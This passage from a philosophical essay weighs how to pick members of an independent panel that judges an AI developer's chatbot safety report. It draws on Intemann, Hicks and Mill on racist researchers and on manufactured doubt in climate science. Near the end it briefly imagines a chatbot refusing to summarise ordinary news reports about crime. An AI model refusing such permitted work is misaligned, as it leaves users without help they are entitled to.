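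Intemann offers a way to reject race science that depends less on that authority. She would seek diversity of experience rather than values, and would give priority to experiences that research has neglected. White people's experience of a society that considers them superior has long shaped research on race, so adding racists is unlikely to expose many new assumptions. This resolves much of the original problem, but it depends on the history of the field, so it would not exclude a hateful view that was new.

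### Mill and the freedom to inquire

Many people will object that marginalising researchers for their values violates freedom of inquiry. Sample quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that when a society silences even a false opinion, it loses the clearer view of the truth that comes from the truth's "collision with error".

Hicks answers with Mill's harm principle, which allows a society to restrict liberty to prevent harm to others. Hicks lists five possible harms from race science: damaged reputations, the moral insult of questioning whether people are fully rational or of equal worth, worse performance by people who fear confirming a stereotype, unfair disbelief of people's testimony, and physical violence. Some of these are controversial. Hicks concedes, for example, that only someone who accepts relational equality would count the insult as a harm.

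Mill may also support Hicks's argument less than Hicks suggests. Hicks quotes Mill's remark in *On Liberty* that opinions lose their immunity when the circumstances make them an instigation to a harmful act. In Mill's example, people should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. An article in a genetics journal is closer to the printed opinion.

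Hicks would have journals, funders and professional societies demand a stronger case for supporting research as its foreseeable harm increases, but doesn't propose a ban. Suppose a study would do 10 units of good if it succeeded and 2 units of harm either way. It would be worth funding if its chance of success were above 20%. If the harm were 6 units, the chance would have to be above 60%. The 2023 consensus report similarly recommended that nobody conduct, fund or publish comparisons between racial groups on sensitive traits without a "compelling justification". Even members of the group who regarded the pursuit of knowledge as an absolute freedom accepted this, though they considered a sound method sufficient justification.

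Requiring a higher standard of evidence is much easier to defend than a ban, because a researcher with good evidence can still meet it. But funders could keep raising the standard, so they should publish the standard they apply and their reasons.

### Doubt in the service of an industry

A tobacco company's scientist may have unobjectionable politics and answer every criticism at length, but the company still benefits as long as the argument continues. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, describe two ways such dissent holds back knowledge. It forces scientists to answer endless unhelpful objections, and it makes them afraid to study some topics or to state their conclusions as firmly as they should.

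Both happened to the climate scientist Michael Mann, co-author of the "hockey stick" graph of rising temperatures. Two critics without training in climate science argued that the pattern came from a statistical convention. Specialists soon pointed out that the critics' analysis had discarded a warming trend as if it were noise. But a newspaper treated one of the critics as a brave outsider, and in 2005 a congressman cited its article in a letter demanding Mann's funding sources, computer code and research history. Mann felt threatened and lost time for research and teaching.

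It is hard to say what makes some dissent harmful. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, once offered $10,000 for work contradicting a major climate report. Wanting a particular result can't be what makes dissent harmful, because scientists often try to get the result their theory predicts. A financial or personal stake isn't enough either, since competition for money and credit can lead researchers to explore different approaches. Caring only about money or politics probably would be enough, but motives are hard to prove, and some climate sceptics sincerely believe what they say.

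Biddle and Leuschner instead base their test on inductive risk. They object to dissent that breaks accepted research standards and systematically protects producers from false alarms by putting the public at greater risk. A reply, *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, argues that hidden agendas and severe consequences are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to be detrimental. It proposes judging dissent by whether the dissenters produced skewed science and spread it effectively to the public.

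Either test could silence an honest critic. An outsider who is right that an accepted standard is faulty will seem to be breaking it, and an honest mistake is not manufactured doubt, even if newspapers repeat it. The tests are safest in fields with well-established standards, such as climate science. AI evaluation has far fewer such standards, and its division between producers and the public is less clear. For example, a false alarm that delays a useful medical model harms patients as well as the developer.

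Doing nothing also has drawbacks. *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt* argues that such criticism can encourage bad intellectual habits in the people exposed to it. For instance, a scientist who has answered a hundred insincere objections might dismiss the next one without reading it, even if it is sound.

Intemann suggests narrower tests for objections rather than for the people who make them. An objection should not revive a claim that researchers have carefully considered and rejected, unless there is new evidence. It should also be relevant to the agreed aims of the research and consistent with them. The rule about new evidence is the most useful, because it prevents repetition without requiring anyone to guess at motives. The rule about aims is riskier, because whoever sets the aims can rule out objections in advance.

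### Four applicants for an evaluation panel

Suppose an independent panel has to judge a developer's safety report on a new chatbot, and the report covers both catastrophic misuse and hate speech. Four people with the necessary technical skills apply to join. The table shows how the panel would treat each applicant under each reply to the problem of pernicious diversity.

| Applicant | Uptake | Equal authority | Odious values |
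|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses catastrophic risk as science fiction | Admit, if willing to answer contrary evidence | Admit | Admit |
| Wants AI development stopped | Admit, if willing to accept that a model has passed a test | Admit | Admit |
| Works as the developer's paid consultant | Admit, if willing to answer objections | Admit | Admit |
| Thinks Roma people are inferior | Admit, if willing to answer objections | Exclude, if he discounts Roma colleagues; otherwise it depends on the kind of equality | Exclude |

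The replies differ only on the applicant who thinks Roma people are inferior. Under the uptake test, he could help decide whether insults to Roma people count as hate speech, as long as he responded diligently to criticism. Formal equality might admit him too, particularly if nobody on the panel was Roma. Hicks's reply rightly excludes him, for a practical reason as well as a moral one, because he can't judge such insults fairly without taking seriously the people they are aimed at.

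The consultant passes all three tests, so the tests can't replace a rule about financial interests. Being paid doesn't make the consultant's arguments wrong, but the panel should not let someone with a stake in the result vote on it.

The table applies Hicks's argument only to people who deny others equal standing, but Hicks's use of the harm principle could extend it much further. The applicant who wants development stopped might say that dismissing catastrophic risk foreseeably endangers billions of people. The applicant who dismisses the risk might reply that stopping AI would deny sick people new treatments. If either could exclude the other for holding harmful values, the panel would lose the disagreement it most needs. Intemann's rule about aims could have the same effect. If the panel's stated aim were "to help the developer release the chatbot safely", objections from someone who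 opposed any release would seem out of place.

### Being consulted, being answered and having a vote

The panel can avoid much of the difficulty by deciding separately whether to consult people about what to test, whether to check and answer their objections, and whether to give them authority over the verdict. Each step requires more trust than the one before.

The panel can consult widely. The consultant probably knows where the system is fragile, and the applicant who wants development stopped may suggest a test nobody else has thought of. To learn how racists disguise insults, though, the panel can study their posts or ask former extremists without inviting someone who will insult its Roma members.

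King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong warn against framing a discussion around opposing positions without separating the kinds of disagreement behind them. The applicants who dismiss catastrophic risk and those who want development stopped might disagree about how likely a disaster is, a question test results can help answer. They might also disagree about how bad a delay would be or whether the developer has any right to take the risk.

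People whose votes could change with the evidence should decide the verdict. Suppose the panel has five members and decides by majority, and three of them would each vote to approve the report with a probability of 80%, independently. If the other two are an applicant who always approves and one who always refuses, their votes cancel out and the panel approves 90% of the time. If both always refuse, it approves only 51% of the time, and if both always approve, 99%. Whoever picks those two members can therefore strongly influence the result, whatever the tests show. To prevent this, the panel could ask every candidate beforehand which results would change their vote, and give no vote to anyone who can't name any. Depending on their answers, this could exclude the applicants at both extremes or neither of them.

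Someone excluded from the panel can still be right about a fault in the system. If the applicant who thinks Roma people are inferior complains that the chatbot refuses to summarise ordinary news reports about crime, someone else can test it on a hundred such reports. The developer can then fix any fault the test reveals without giving the applicant a seat on the panel.
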